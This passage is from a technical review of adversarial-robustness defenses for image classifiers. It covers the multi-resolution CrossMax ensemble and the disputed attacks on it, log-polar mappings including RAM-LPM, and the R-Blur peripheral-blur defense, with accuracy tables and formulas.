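| Stack and layer probes | 87.1% | 53.1% | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Three such models combined | 90.2% | 71.9% | 67.7% | 48.2% |
| The same three with adversarial training | 87.0% | 78.1% | 61.2% | 51.3% |
| Best earlier network, adversarially trained | | 73.7% | | 42.7% |

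If these numbers were right, a few changes to the input and the output would have matched the results of years of work on adversarial training, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Fort and Lakshminarayanan presented the paper as a poster at a 2024 workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

The reported accuracies already called for caution. The CIFAR-10 figures rest on 128 test images, so 71.9 percent has a standard error of about 4 points. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also list the accuracy remaining after each attack in the suite, which is lower. On CIFAR-100, the three combined models kept 37.3 percent without adversarial training, below the best earlier network, and 43.0 percent with it. The headline figures apparently come from feeding the finished adversarial images back into the model. Because the model is randomized anew on each run, some images that had fooled it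 once no longer did.

Robust accuracy also appeared only at small learning rates, and it peaked early in training and then fell. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern in random defenses, which weaken as the network learns to ignore the randomness.

### Why the attacks fell short

In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) traced the defense's apparent strength to gradient masking caused by its randomness and its way of combining predictions.

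The random noise is several times larger than the perturbation budget, so Zhang and colleagues averaged the gradient over about 100 draws at each step.

CrossMax hides gradients in a less obvious way. In the small example, probes 1 and 2 both rank "dog" first, so the first step subtracts each probe's dog score from itself. The result is zero and stays zero if the image changes slightly, so the attacker's gradient doesn't show how to lower the dog's final score. The cat's final score depends only on probe 2, so probes 1 and 3 contribute no gradient. The attacker could still succeed here by attacking probe 2. With many layers and a hundred classes, however, the probe that supplies the third-highest score can change at every step and with every random draw, so the attack keeps switching targets. A plain average avoids this problem because every probe always contributes to the gradient.

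Images made on a copy of the model with a plain average fooled the original more often than a direct attack did. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had run a similar check on CIFAR-100. When they replaced the last step of CrossMax with an average, robust accuracy fell from 57.8 to 39.1 percent. They found this moderate drop reassuring because they reasoned that masked gradients would have made accuracy collapse. But they attacked each version separately, and the randomness could have masked the gradients of both. It is more informative to attack the averaged version and then test the resulting images on the original.

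The other reassuring sign was that attacks starting from a blank image produced recognizable pictures. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that models whose attacks look meaningful to people are also robust. But these attacks ran for 400 steps with no tight limit on the perturbation, so random errors could average out. The pictures also seem to come from the network with only stacked resolutions, without CrossMax, so they are weak evidence about the gradients of the full defense.

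With both changes in place, robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 62 to 11 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 48 to 14 percent on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 result is about what a classifier would score by giving every image the same label. Such a classifier would score 1 percent on CIFAR-100, so the defense retains some robustness there, though far less than adversarial training provides.

### A bug in the attack, and the reply

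The first version of Zhang and colleagues' paper reported robust accuracy near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, explained why that was too low. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and limited the changes in each round to 8/255, but each round started from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the changes added up. When Fort reran the code, the perturbation measured 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four. Twenty rounds could in theory reach 160/255, and one published example had reached 83/255, about ten times the limit, which visibly damaged the image.

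Fort found the error in December 2024, and Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged it within days. The corrected paper, retitled *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, gives the 11 and 14 percent figures above. The original version claimed a complete break, but the corrected one finds that the defense keeps a small part of its reported robustness.

Fort also objects in the note that Zhang and colleagues had attacked a quick demonstration version. Using all 54 layers of a ResNet-152 and an attack that respected the budget, Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20 percent on CIFAR-100. That is higher than 14 percent, but less than half of the 46 percent in the original paper for a single model with layer probes. Since a better attack can only lower the figure, Fort's own test supports the main finding that the first evaluation was too weak.

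In the master's thesis *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, Jabary (2025) describes separate experiments with the released code and reaches a similar view, that the design is promising but "zero-cost robustness" is out of reach without adversarial training.

Fort also questioned whether some of the perturbations that fooled the strong version should count as successful attacks, because they seemed to change what people saw too. At a lecture in November 2024, Fort showed the audience an attacked picture of a house, which the model labeled a road, and one of the sea, which it labeled a mountain. When asked to choose from a short list of classes, most of the audience agreed with the model. If this happened often, robust accuracy at 8/255 would understate how well a model matches human vision, particularly on 32 by 32 pictures that are already hard to recognize.

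Two hand-picked images and a short list of answers can't show how often attacked images are ambiguous. Ambiguity would also affect adversarially trained networks, and the best of them kept 42.7 percent accuracy at this budget, so it is unlikely to account for most of the gap. A proper test would show people attacked images from several defenses, mixed with clean ones, and let them choose among all the classes.

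## Log-polar mapping

Log-polar mapping spaces its samples much as a retinal warp does, but arranges them on a grid whose axes are the angle around the fixation point and the logarithm of the distance from it. A change in an object's size or orientation then becomes a shift in the network's input, which convolutional networks handle well. Most research on log-polar networks is about this property, and far fewer experiments have tested these networks against small adversarial pixel perturbations.

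### The formula and its symmetries

If the fixation point is (x₀, y₀), a pixel at (x, y) has the log-polar coordinates

$$\rho = \ln\sqrt{(x-x_0)^2+(y-y_0)^2} = \ln r, \qquad \theta = \operatorname{atan2}(y-y_0,\; x-x_0)$$

where r is the distance from the fixation point and atan2 returns the angle over the full circle. To build the network's input, a program steps through evenly spaced values of ρ and θ. For each pair, it reads the image at x = x₀ + e^ρ cos θ and y = y₀ + e^ρ sin θ, usually with bilinear interpolation.

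Complex numbers make the symmetries easy to see. If we write the pixel's position relative to the fixation point as z = re^{iθ}, then ln z = ρ + iθ, so the two log-polar coordinates are the two parts of a single logarithm. Enlarging the image by a factor s and rotating it by an angle φ multiplies z by se^{iφ}, and the logarithm turns this multiplication into an addition:

$$\ln(s e^{i\varphi} z) = (\rho + \ln s) + i(\theta + \varphi)$$

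Doubling the size adds ln 2, or 0.693, to every point's ρ, and a quarter turn adds π/2, or 1.571, to every point's θ. Moving the fixation point subtracts a constant c from z, and because log(z − c) is not log z plus a constant, different points shift by different amounts. The table lists three points by their positions in pixels relative to the fixation point. The other entries are (ρ, θ) pairs.

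| Point | Original | Image doubled | Quarter turn | Fixation moved 5 pixels right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | (2.303, 0) | (2.996, 0) | (2.303, 1.571) | (1.609, 0) |
| (0, 20) | (2.996, 1.571) | (3.689, 1.571) | (2.996, 3.142) | (3.026, 1.816) |
| (100, 0) | (4.605, 0) | (5.298, 0) | (4.605, 1.571) | (4.554, 0) |

In the last column, ρ changes by −0.693, +0.030 and −0.051, and only the middle point changes its angle. A small movement of the gaze therefore distorts the log-polar image, most of all near the center. Kurbiel and Khaleghian (2020), in *RetinotopicNet*, call this the mapping's one huge drawback. Their small network compensates by sampling each image several times.

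Jérémie and colleagues sample 224 angles and 224 radii, from 1/32 of the image's half-width to the full half-width. That range covers five doublings, so doubling an object's size shifts it by about 45 of the 224 radial positions. A quarter turn shifts it by 56 of the 224 angular positions. The angle axis wraps around, so a rotation loses nothing, but an object that grows too much runs off the outer end of the radial axis.

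### Schwartz's version

The plain formula breaks down at the fixation point, where r is 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity. Programs avoid this by starting at a small ring and leaving a hole inside it. Eric Schwartz, who modeled the map from the retina to the primary visual cortex, removed the problem with a small positive constant a:

$$w = \ln(z + a)$$

At the fixation point, w is now ln a. Along the horizontal direction, the magnification is 1/(r + a), where a is 0.75 degrees in Horton and Hoyt's measurements. The formula describes half of the visual field, because each side of the brain maps the opposite half. A mirror image covers the other half, with a cut along the vertical line through the fixation point.

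The constant a weakens the symmetries near the center. Doubling an object's size moves a point on the horizontal axis by ln((2r + a)/(r + a)). With a at 0.75 degrees, a point 10 degrees out moves by 0.66, close to the ideal ln 2 ≈ 0.693, but a point half a degree out moves by only 0.34. Very close to the center, ln(z + a) is approximately ln a + z/a, which is an enlarged picture of the scene, so rotating the scene rotates the picture instead of shifting it. The cortex therefore converts size and rotation into shifts only outside the most central part of vision, which people use for most detailed looking.

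### How far apart the samples are

If a ring of radius r has W samples, neighboring samples are 2πr/W pixels apart. The grid in *FoAViS* (Hassler, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) has 64 rings of 64 samples, with radii from 1 pixel to the full width of a 224-pixel image. At a radius of 2 pixels, neighboring samples are 0.2 pixels apart, so about five fall within each pixel. At a radius of 100 pixels, they are 9.8 pixels apart.

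The spacing between samples reaches one pixel at a radius of about 10 pixels. Hassler and colleagues calculate that the oversampled disk inside this radius covers less than 1 percent of the image but takes 44 percent of the samples. About 35 percent of all samples fall on pixels that the grid has already sampled. As with the retinal warp, oversampling can't add detail that the image doesn't contain.

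Log-polar sampling causes aliasing far from the center. At a radius of 100 pixels, each sample represents roughly 84 pixels, but bilinear interpolation uses only four of them. Hassler and colleagues reduce aliasing by averaging 16 readings from a grid four times finer. Like other averaging, this should do little against an L-infinity attack.

### Tolerance to rotation and scale

Because the mapping depends so heavily on the fixation point, Esteves, Allen-Blanchette and colleagues (2017), in *Polar Transformer Networks*, trained a network to choose it. Their model has three parts:

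1. A small convolutional network gives every position in the image a score. The fixation point is the centroid of the scores, that is, the average position weighted by score.
2. A resampling step maps the image to log-polar coordinates around that point.
3. An ordinary convolutional network classifies the result. It pads the top of the log-polar image with rows from the bottom and vice versa, because those rows are neighbors on the circle.

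Esteves and colleagues used the centroid instead of the highest-scoring position so that gradients could train the scoring network. A white-box attacker can use the same gradients to move the fixation point.

Their small model had an error rate of 1.83 percent on handwritten digits rotated to random angles, compared with 5.76 percent for an ordinary network of similar size. A log-polar network that always fixated on the center of the image had an error rate of 2.6 percent, so choosing the fixation point helped even though most of the digits were already centered. Adding more rotations to the training images still improved the results. In theory a rotation only shifts the log-polar image, but in practice interpolation changes the values slightly.

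*S2P-Net* (2026) separates the effect of the logarithm from that of the polar coordinates by comparing two versions of one network on a four-class dataset, one with evenly spaced rings and one with logarithmically spaced rings. Neither version was trained on rescaled images. When the test objects shrank to less than 0.8 of their original size, the logarithmic version was about 20 percentage points more accurate.

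Jérémie and colleagues tested the idea on the full ImageNet dataset. They retrained ResNets, already trained on ordinary images, on log-polar images with the fixation point at the center of the hand-drawn box around the object. As a control, they retrained the same networks on circular crops. For each image, they searched for the most damaging rotation (in steps of 15 degrees), the most damaging reduction in size (down to a tenth) and the most damaging of 121 fixation points.

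| Network | Unaltered images | Worst rotation | Worst reduction | Worst fixation point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet | 81.7% | 46.1% | near chance | 55.9% |
| Retrained on circular crops | 82.5% | 37.4% | near chance | 57.5% |
| Retrained on log-polar images | 77.4% | 55.4% | 53.6% | 10.1% |

The log-polar network lost about 5 points on unaltered images and gained 18 points over the control under the worst rotation. It tolerated shrinking of the images but not enlargement, which hurt it slightly more than it hurt the other networks, presumably because the outer parts of the object fell outside the grid.

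The log-polar network's average accuracy also overstates its tolerance of rotation. The network was at least 76.4 percent accurate at every angle, almost the same as for upright images. But different images failed at different angles, and choosing the worst angle for each one reduced accuracy to 55.4 percent. The drop is probably due partly to interpolation and partly to the ResNet, which tolerates shifts only approximately.

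But the last column shows that the network is wrong about nine times out of ten if the gaze lands in the wrong place. Jérémie and colleagues use this sensitivity to locate objects. They run the network from many fixation points and pick the one where it is most confident that the object is present. That point fell inside the object's bounding box for 85 percent of images, compared with 79 percent for the network trained on circular crops. In a defense, however, the same sensitivity gives an attacker a good reason to try to move the gaze.

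### Why this does not stop pixel attacks

Jérémie and colleagues use "attack" to mean a search that changes the whole image with a single rotation, zoom or shift. They chose such changes because a carefully designed pixel perturbation is unlikely to occur in nature. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) found that following the gradient finds damaging pixel perturbations well but doesn't reliably find the worst rotation or shift, so trying many rotations and shifts works better.

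Rotation invariance does not imply robustness to adversarial perturbations. If a network gives the same answer for every rotated copy of any image, a perturbation that fools it on the upright image also fools it on every rotated copy of the attacked image. Perfect rotation invariance therefore makes the adversarial example more durable, because rotating the image can no longer undo it.

Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested three designs that build rotation into their filters instead of mapping the image to log-polar coordinates. On CIFAR-10, one of these designs reduced the success rate of rotation attacks from 77.9 to 52.1 percent, but it reduced the success rate of attacks that bend the image locally only from 83.4 to 83.1 percent. They also ran two standard pixel attacks, the fast gradient sign method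 and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. These attacks fooled the networks completely in almost every case, and the rotation-based designs added no significant robustness.

*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) argues the opposite, that building rotation and scale symmetry into a network could provide a defense even without adversarial training. The reasoning is that adversarial perturbations often violate the symmetries of natural images, so a network that respects those symmetries should be less sensitive to the perturbations. This is plausible but not guaranteed. Rotation symmetry makes the network treat an image and its rotated copies alike, but it doesn't directly limit how fast the output changes in other directions, and an attacker who changes pixels can choose any direction.

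Invariance may even make a classifier less robust. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, studied circular shifts, in which whatever leaves one edge of the image comes back at the other. Rotating an image shifts its log-polar version in this way along the angle axis. Their simplest case is a classifier that must distinguish a white dot from a black dot on a gray background. Let gray be 0, white +1 and black −1. A linear classifier that is invariant to circular shifts has to give every pixel the same weight, so it can use only the sum of the pixels, which is +1 or −1. In a 32 by 32 image, lowering every pixel by just over 1/1,024 makes the white dot's sum negative and changes the answer. A classifier that used only the pixel at the dot's position would withstand a change almost a thousand times larger.

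Singla and colleagues proved a similar result for some simple neural networks and found that shift invariance also reduced robustness on real datasets. But ordinary convolutional networks already tolerate shifts, so a log-polar network mostly exchanges one invariance for another. It is not obvious from the theory whether this makes the network easier or harder to attack.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that robustness to small L-infinity noise can conflict with robustness to rotations and shifts. In its artificial task, each image contains one informative pixel and many weakly informative ones. A model that relies on the informative pixel withstands the noise, but a slight rotation or shift can hide that pixel among the others. A model that relies on the weak pixels is unaffected by their positions, but small changes to all of them add up and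 cause errors. Natural images may not behave this way, but the proof rules out any general argument that tolerance to movement brings resistance to noise.

### A log-polar network under attack

Kiritani and Ono (2020), in *Recurrent Attention Model with Log-Polar Mapping is Robust Against Adversarial Attacks*, did attack a log-polar network with small pixel perturbations. Their model, RAM-LPM, takes a series of log-polar glimpses of an image. Each glimpse covers the area between two circles around the current fixation point, on H rings of W samples. The rings have

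$$\rho_h = \frac{(h-1)\,\rho_{max} + (H-h)\,\rho_{min}}{H-1}, \qquad h = 1, \dots, H$$

The paper has a minus sign between the two terms of the numerator, but it must be a plus, because otherwise the innermost ring, h = 1, would not lie at ρ_min.

Each glimpse goes through two pathways, named after the brain's division between recognizing objects and locating them. Each pathway has its own convolutional network followed by an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one glimpse to the next. Both pathways also receive the glimpse's coordinates.

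- The "what" pathway produces the scores for the classes. Kiritani and Ono trained it with ordinary backpropagation.
- The "where" pathway produces the average position of the next fixation point, and the model draws the actual point at random around it. Because backpropagation can't pass through a random draw, they trained this pathway with REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method, and rewarded it when the final answer was right.

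The starting point is also random, within the central part of the image. After ten glimpses, the model classifies the image. Averaging the scores from 20 complete runs gave 64.8 percent accuracy on the ImageNet validation images.

Kiritani and Ono attacked a single run of ten glimpses with an L-infinity budget of 2/255, half the usual ImageNet budget. They used PGD with up to 300 steps of 0.2/255, and SPSA with up to 100 steps. SPSA is a gradient-free attack that estimates the slope of the loss from random changes to the image, in this case 8,192 per step. They tested the images at their original size, padded to a square, and after shrinking and cropping them to 224 by 224 pixels. They attacked only images that the model had classified correctly.

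| | PGD, original size | PGD, 224 pixels | SPSA, original size | SPSA, 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images tested | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Wrong before the attack | 441 | 502 | 124 | 144 |
| Fooled by the attack | 269 | 436 | 17 | 55 |
| Still correct | 290 | 62 | 159 | 101 |
| Robust accuracy | 29.0% | 6.2% | 53.0% | 33.7% |

RAM-LPM's 29.0 percent accuracy under attack looks high for a network without adversarial training. Shah and colleagues' plain ResNet and their version of the retinal warp both had about 0 percent at nearly the same perturbation budget. At 224 pixels, the size that most other papers use, RAM-LPM kept only 6.2 percent. SPSA lowered accuracy less than PGD at both sizes, so RAM-LPM passes the black-box check for gradient masking.

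### Why image size made such a difference

Larger images should, if anything, help an L-infinity attacker. The attacker could use interpolation to enlarge a perturbation that works on a smaller version of the image. Its largest change would stay within the budget, and the model would pick up nearly the same pattern because it takes the same number of samples from an image of any size. A perfect attack should therefore do about as well on the larger version as on the smaller one.

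The two versions also differ in other ways. Kiritani and Ono trained the model on images of 512 by 512 pixels, so the smaller test images were blurrier than the training images, as well as cropped. Accuracy before the attack was 49.8 percent at 224 pixels and 55.9 percent at the original size, and the model probably favored the correct class by a smaller margin on the smaller images. Even so, PGD fooled the model on 88 percent of the correctly classified images at 224 pixels and only 48 percent at the original size. A good part of that gap probably comes from the attack.

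The random gaze is a likely explanation. In a large image, each glimpse skips most of the pixels away from its center, and a slightly different fixation point reads different ones. The gradient from one run may therefore cover pixels that the next run never reads. In a small image, the glimpses share more pixels, so gradients from different runs agree better. Averaging the gradient over many random runs at each step would help the attacker most on large images, but Kiritani and Ono describe no such averaging. However, they found that reducing the step size from 0.5/255 to 0.2/255 made PGD more successful, so the result depended on how they tuned the attack.

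PGD also followed only the "what" pathway. It treated the fixation points as given, although the "where" pathway had learned to choose them from the image. The gradient therefore lacked the extra term that a learned, random gaze requires, which accounts for how a perturbation could make a damaging gaze more likely. This omission could be especially serious for a log-polar network, because accuracy fell sharply in Jérémie and colleagues' experiment when the fixation point was wrong. SPSA includes the gaze because it uses the whole model's output, but the random fixation points make its estimates noisier.

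The randomness can also make the attack look stronger than it was. Averaging 20 runs makes the model more accurate than a single run, so separate runs must sometimes disagree. Some of the 269 images that PGD "fooled" may have been misclassified only because the model happened to look at a bad spot when Kiritani and Ono checked the result. Running each image many times before and after the attack would distinguish these images from the ones PGD did fool.

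The experiment also does not show how much the log-polar mapping contributed, because Kiritani and Ono reported no results under the same attacks for an ordinary network or for a version of RAM-LPM with square glimpses. They cite another group's finding that a glimpse-based model with square crops was an inadequate defense, but that model differed in too many other ways for a fair comparison. A stronger attack would probably leave fewer than 290 images.

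### Newer log-polar systems

Recent work has concentrated on accuracy and efficiency. *Foveated sensing with KNN-convolutional neural networks* (Blauch, Alvarez and Konkle, 2025) starts from Schwartz's map but does not force the samples onto a rectangular grid, which needs the same number of angles on every ring. If the rings follow ln(r + a), such a grid crowds the samples together around the small rings while the gaps between rings stay comparatively wide, which stretches the filters. Blauch and colleagues instead choose the number of angles on each ring so that samples are spaced equally along the ring and between rings. The samples no longer form a grid, so each filter works on a sample's nearest neighbors.

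A log-polar image also changes the orientation of edges depending on where they are. A vertical edge to the right of the fixation point runs along the angle axis, while one directly above it runs along the radius axis. A network trained to detect vertical edges in ordinary photographs therefore finds them in different orientations in different places. This probably explains a gap in accuracy in *FOVI* (Blauch, Alvarez and Konkle, 2026), which compares three ways of feeding about 4,000 samples to DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model. With one fixation on ImageNet, the small version of the model reached 70.0 percent with the paper's sensor, 69.3 percent with an evenly shrunken image and 64.3 percent with a log-polar grid. The paper's main experiments measure accuracy and the amount of computation, and include no adversarial attack.

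FoAViS keeps the rectangular log-polar grid because ordinary convolutional networks can process it. It takes four glimpses, combines them in a memory laid out like the original image, and learns where to look while it learns to classify. On ImageNet, it scored 68.5 percent, compared with 70.5 percent for a similar network that saw the whole image at once with the same total number of pixels. Hassler and colleagues compare the learned gaze with human gaze, and their main experiments don't attack the model either. An attack on FoAViS would differ from one on RAM-LPM. At test time, FoAViS always looks at the highest-scoring position, so an attacker would have no randomness to average over but would need BPDA to get a useful gradient for the gaze.

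## Blurring and desaturating the periphery

R-Blur (short for Retina Blur) blurs pixels far from the fixation point and removes some of their color. Unlike crops, warps and log-polar grids, it leaves every pixel in place. Shah and colleagues built it to test their idea that a lifetime of low-fidelity peripheral vision makes people robust. In their tests, it improved robustness far more than the retinal warp did, but much of the gain came from the random noise that R-Blur adds before blurring.

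### How R-Blur works

Given an image and a fixation point, the program goes through these steps:

1. It adds Gaussian noise to every pixel, to imitate the irregular firing of cells in the retina.
2. It makes a color copy and a gray copy of the noisy image.
3. It computes each pixel's eccentricity and converts it to two acuity values, one for color vision (the cones) and one for gray vision (the rods).
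4. It blurs each copy, more strongly where that copy's acuity is lower.
5. It mixes the two copies pixel by pixel, weighting each by its acuity.

For a pixel at (x, y), a fixation point at (x₀, y₀) and an image W pixels wide, the eccentricity is

$$e = \frac{\max(|x-x_0|,\,|y-y_0|)}{W}$$

Points of equal eccentricity form a square around the fixation point instead of a circle, so the program can cut out whole rectangular blocks and blur them quickly.

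Acuity follows whichever is higher of two curves, a Laplace curve that drops steeply near the fixation point and a Cauchy curve with a long tail:

$$D(e) = \max\left[\exp\!\left(-\frac{e}{s}\right),\; \frac{0.255}{1+(e/2.5s)^2}\right]$$

Color acuity, D_C, uses s = 0.12. Gray acuity is D_R = 0.12(1 − D), with s = 0.09. It is zero at the fixation point, where the retina has no rods, and never exceeds 0.12. The paper prints the curves without scaling them, which gives a color acuity of 4.17 at the fixation point and therefore a negative blur width. The version here divides each curve by its peak. The program presumably does the same, because this scaling gives a maximum blur width of about 11 pixels, close to the 10.9 the paper reports.

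The blur width, which is the standard deviation of the Gaussian filter, and the final pixel value are

$$\sigma = \beta W (1 - D), \qquad v = \frac{v_C D_C + v_R D_R}{D_C + D_R}$$

Here β is 0.05, D is the acuity of the copy in question, and v_C and v_R are the pixel's values in the blurred color and gray copies. For a 224-pixel image, βW is 11.2.

A pixel 10 pixels from the fixation point has an eccentricity of 10/224, or 0.045. Its color acuity is exp(−0.045/0.12), or 0.69, so its blur width is 11.2 × (1 − 0.69), or 3.5 pixels. A pixel 100 pixels away has an eccentricity of 0.446, where the Cauchy curve is higher than the exponential and gives a color acuity of 0.08. Its blur width is 11.2 × (1 − 0.08), or 10.3 pixels.

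| | 10 pixels away | 100 pixels away |
|---|---|---|
| Color acuity | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Blur width, color copy | 3.5 pixels | 10.3 pixels |
| Gray acuity | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Blur width, gray copy | 10.7 pixels | 9.9 pixels |
| Weight of the color copy | 94% | 41% |
| Strength left in stripes that repeat every 20 pixels (color copy) | 55% | under 1% |
| Strength left in stripes that repeat every 100 pixels (color copy) | 98% | 81% |

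The last two rows use the standard formula for a Gaussian blur, which multiplies the amplitude of a pattern that repeats every p pixels by exp(−2π²σ²/p²). An attacker can therefore do little with fine patterns in the periphery, but broad patterns pass through the blur almost unchanged. The periphery also keeps a good deal of color, as the eye's periphery does.

The actual blur is milder than this because the program changes it in steps, by rounding acuity to a few levels, and has a "viewing distance" setting that widens the sharp area. In the tests, the sharpest level covered a square 48 pixels wide around the fixation point, so the near pixel in the example would have been almost unblurred.

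The noise has a standard deviation of 0.125 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 32 gray levels, roughly 16 times the largest L-infinity budget in the tests. It is added before the blur, which removes most of it in the periphery. A Gaussian blur of width σ divides the standard deviation of independent noise by about 3.5σ, which leaves less than one gray level at 100 pixels. The blur therefore removes fine detail from the periphery, and the noise masks it at the center.

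During training, Shah and colleagues chose a random fixation point for each group of 32 images and varied the viewing distance. During testing, they averaged the logits over five fixation points predicted by DeepGaze-III. The predictor starts with the gaze at the top left corner, produces a map of where a person would probably look next, and draws a point from that map. It then masks the area around the point so that the next one lands elsewhere.

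### Accuracy under attack

These are the accuracies under 25 steps of APGD at three L-infinity budgets.

| Images | Network | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain ResNet | 56% | 18% | 0% |
| | R-Blur | 84% | 77% | 57% |
| Ecoset, 10 classes | Plain ResNet | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| | R-Blur | 81% | 70% | 44% |
| Ecoset, 565 classes | Plain ResNet | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| | R-Blur | 44% | 26% | 6% |
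| ImageNet | Plain ResNet | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | R-Blur | 35% | 18% | 2% |

A gain from 0 to 35 percent on ImageNet is large for a network trained without attacked images, but it nearly vanishes at a perturbation size of 0.008, half the usual ImageNet budget.

The results under L2 attacks were similar. On ten Ecoset classes, R-Blur kept 81 percent accuracy at both an L2 budget of 0.5 and an L-infinity budget of 0.002, while the plain network kept 16 and 27 percent, respectively. The gain was somewhat larger under L2, as we would expect from a transform that averages pixels. Reddy and colleagues found the reverse with their foveated models.

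R-Blur also lowers clean accuracy. The next table compares R-Blur with a network that Shah and colleagues adversarially trained at an L-infinity budget of 0.008. The "attacked" columns are averages over the L-infinity and L2 budgets, and the "corrupted" columns are averages over common corruptions.

| Network | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | ImageNet, corrupted | Ecoset, clean | Ecoset, attacked | Ecoset, corrupted |
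|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet | 70.3% | 0.1% | 33.6% | 71.2% | 0.8% | 39.4% |
| R-Blur | 60.5% | 17.2% | 39.0% | 63.3% | 23.8% | 45.6% |
| Adversarial training | 61.3% | 43.5% | 34.2% | 61.1% | 47.5% | 38.5% |

On ImageNet, R-Blur loses about as much clean accuracy as adversarial training and gains less than half as much robustness. It still did better than VOneBlock, a simulated V1 placed in front of a ResNet, which averaged 11.9 percent accuracy under the same attacks. R-Blur has only a modest compute advantage over adversarial training. On one graphics card, it trained on 369 images per second, against 232 for adversarial training and 410 for the plain network. At inference, however, averaging over five preset fixation points slowed it to 111 images per second, against 370 for the plain ResNet.

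R-Blur clearly wins on common corruptions, especially severe ones. On ImageNet, its accuracy at the mildest of five severities was 52 percent, about the same as the plain network's 53. At the worst severity, it was 23 percent, compared with 18 for adversarial training and 13 for the plain network. Shah and colleagues left Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur out of this test because R-Blur applies both. But seven of the remaining 17 corruptions are other kinds of noise or blur, so R-Blur had already been exposed to similar distortions. Shah and colleagues reply that robustness to one kind of noise doesn't usually carry over to others.

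### Certified accuracy

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. A certificate instead proves that no attack within a stated distance can change the answer. Shah and colleagues certified R-Blur with an existing method called randomized smoothing, which turns a classifier into a vote. The program makes 100,000 copies of an image, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability p of winning on a noisy copy, no perturbation can change the vote as long as its L2 norm is below

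$$R = \sigma_c\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here σ_c is the standard deviation of the added noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, if σ_c is 0.25 and p is 97.7 percent, R is 0.25 × 2, or 0.5. The program can only estimate p from the copies, so it uses a cautious estimate that makes the certificate hold with at least 99.9 percent confidence. The certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of images that the vote classifies correctly and certifies to at least that radius.

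R-Blur was compared, on 200 images from each dataset, with a network trained on Gaussian noise alone. Both networks were trained with noise of 0.125. When the certification noise was also 0.125, the noise-trained network did slightly better. When it was 0.25, R-Blur was more than 10 points ahead at a radius of about 1 on ImageNet, probably because blurring averages away much of the extra noise. A network trained on noise of 0.25 would have been a fairer comparison at that setting.

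The certificate covers the vote over 100,000 noisy copies, not the R-Blur network that APGD attacked. The guarantee comes from the added noise, and the same procedure can be applied to any classifier. The guaranteed region is also small in L-infinity terms, since an L2 radius of 1 includes every perturbation of a 224 by 224 color image only up to 1/√150,528, or about 0.0026, per value.

Shah and colleagues note that the certified accuracies at radii of about 0.5 and 1 are close to R-Blur's accuracies under APGD at the same L2 budgets, and conclude that the attack results are reliable. The match is only mildly reassuring, because the two sets of accuracies come from different classifiers. Their noise-free experiment is more useful. R-Blur trained without noise still reached over half the certified accuracy of the full version, so the blur and desaturation must contribute something themselves.

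### Where the gain comes from

To measure the effect of each part, Shah and colleagues removed the parts one at a time. They also tried versions with no fixation point, which process the whole image the same way. The tests used ten Ecoset classes and a budget of 0.008. With about 1,000 test images, each figure has a standard error of up to about 1.5 points.

| Version | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
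| Complete R-Blur | 89% | 44% |
| Five preset fixation points instead of predicted ones | 88% | 45% |
| No desaturation | 89% | 43% |
| One fixation point, at the center | 88% | 34% |
| No blur | 87% | 17% |
| No noise | 90% | 11% |
| Uniform blur and noise | 85% | 36% |
| Noise only | 91% | 30% |
| Uniform blur only | 88% | 5% |
| Uniform desaturation only | 92% | 0% |

Noise has the largest effect. Removing it lowers accuracy under attack by 33 points, and adding noise alone to a plain network raises that accuracy from 0 to 30 percent. Desaturation adds at most one point, which is within the margin of error.

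R-Blur without the blur still has the noise and the five fixation points, yet it scores 17 percent, while noise alone scores 30. Training settings may explain this mismatch, since for ten classes the paper lists a learning rate of 0.1 for R-Blur and 0.4 for the network trained on noise. Comparisons between the two halves of the table are therefore a little uncertain.

Uniform blur with noise is the best control for foveation, because it keeps R-Blur's main components but has no fixation point. Its robust accuracy is 36 percent, 8 points below that of R-Blur with five fixation points, and its clean accuracy is 4 points lower. With a single fixation point, R-Blur's robust accuracy is only 34 percent, so it is no more robust than uniform blur, though it is slightly more accurate on clean images. The extra robustness comes from averaging over five fixation points.

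That average may not need a fovea either. A uniformly blurred image looks the same from every fixation point, but a developer could shift or rescale it and average the results. Shah and colleagues didn't test that combination. Their RandAffine baseline, which averages five views without blur or noise, scored 0 percent at this budget, so averaging helps only when something else makes the network harder to attack.

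The ImageNet results give a cleaner comparison with noise, because both networks used the same learning rate there.

| Network, ImageNet | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform blur | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Noise | 34% | 10% | 0% |
| R-Blur | 35% | 18% | 2% |

At the smallest budget, noise accounts for nearly all of the gain. At a budget of 0.004, it accounts for a little over half, and the rest of R-Blur adds 8 points. Shah and colleagues stress this part of the result, arguing that noise helps less as the perturbations grow and the dataset gets harder.

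The amount of blur seems to matter little. Raising β above 0.01 had no significant effect on clean or robust accuracy, and at 0.01 the blur is at most about 2 pixels wide, a fifth of the maximum the paper used. For uniform blur, the gains stopped at a width of 8 pixels. So the results don't depend on copying the eye's acuity curve closely, and a slight blur away from the fixation point may be enough.

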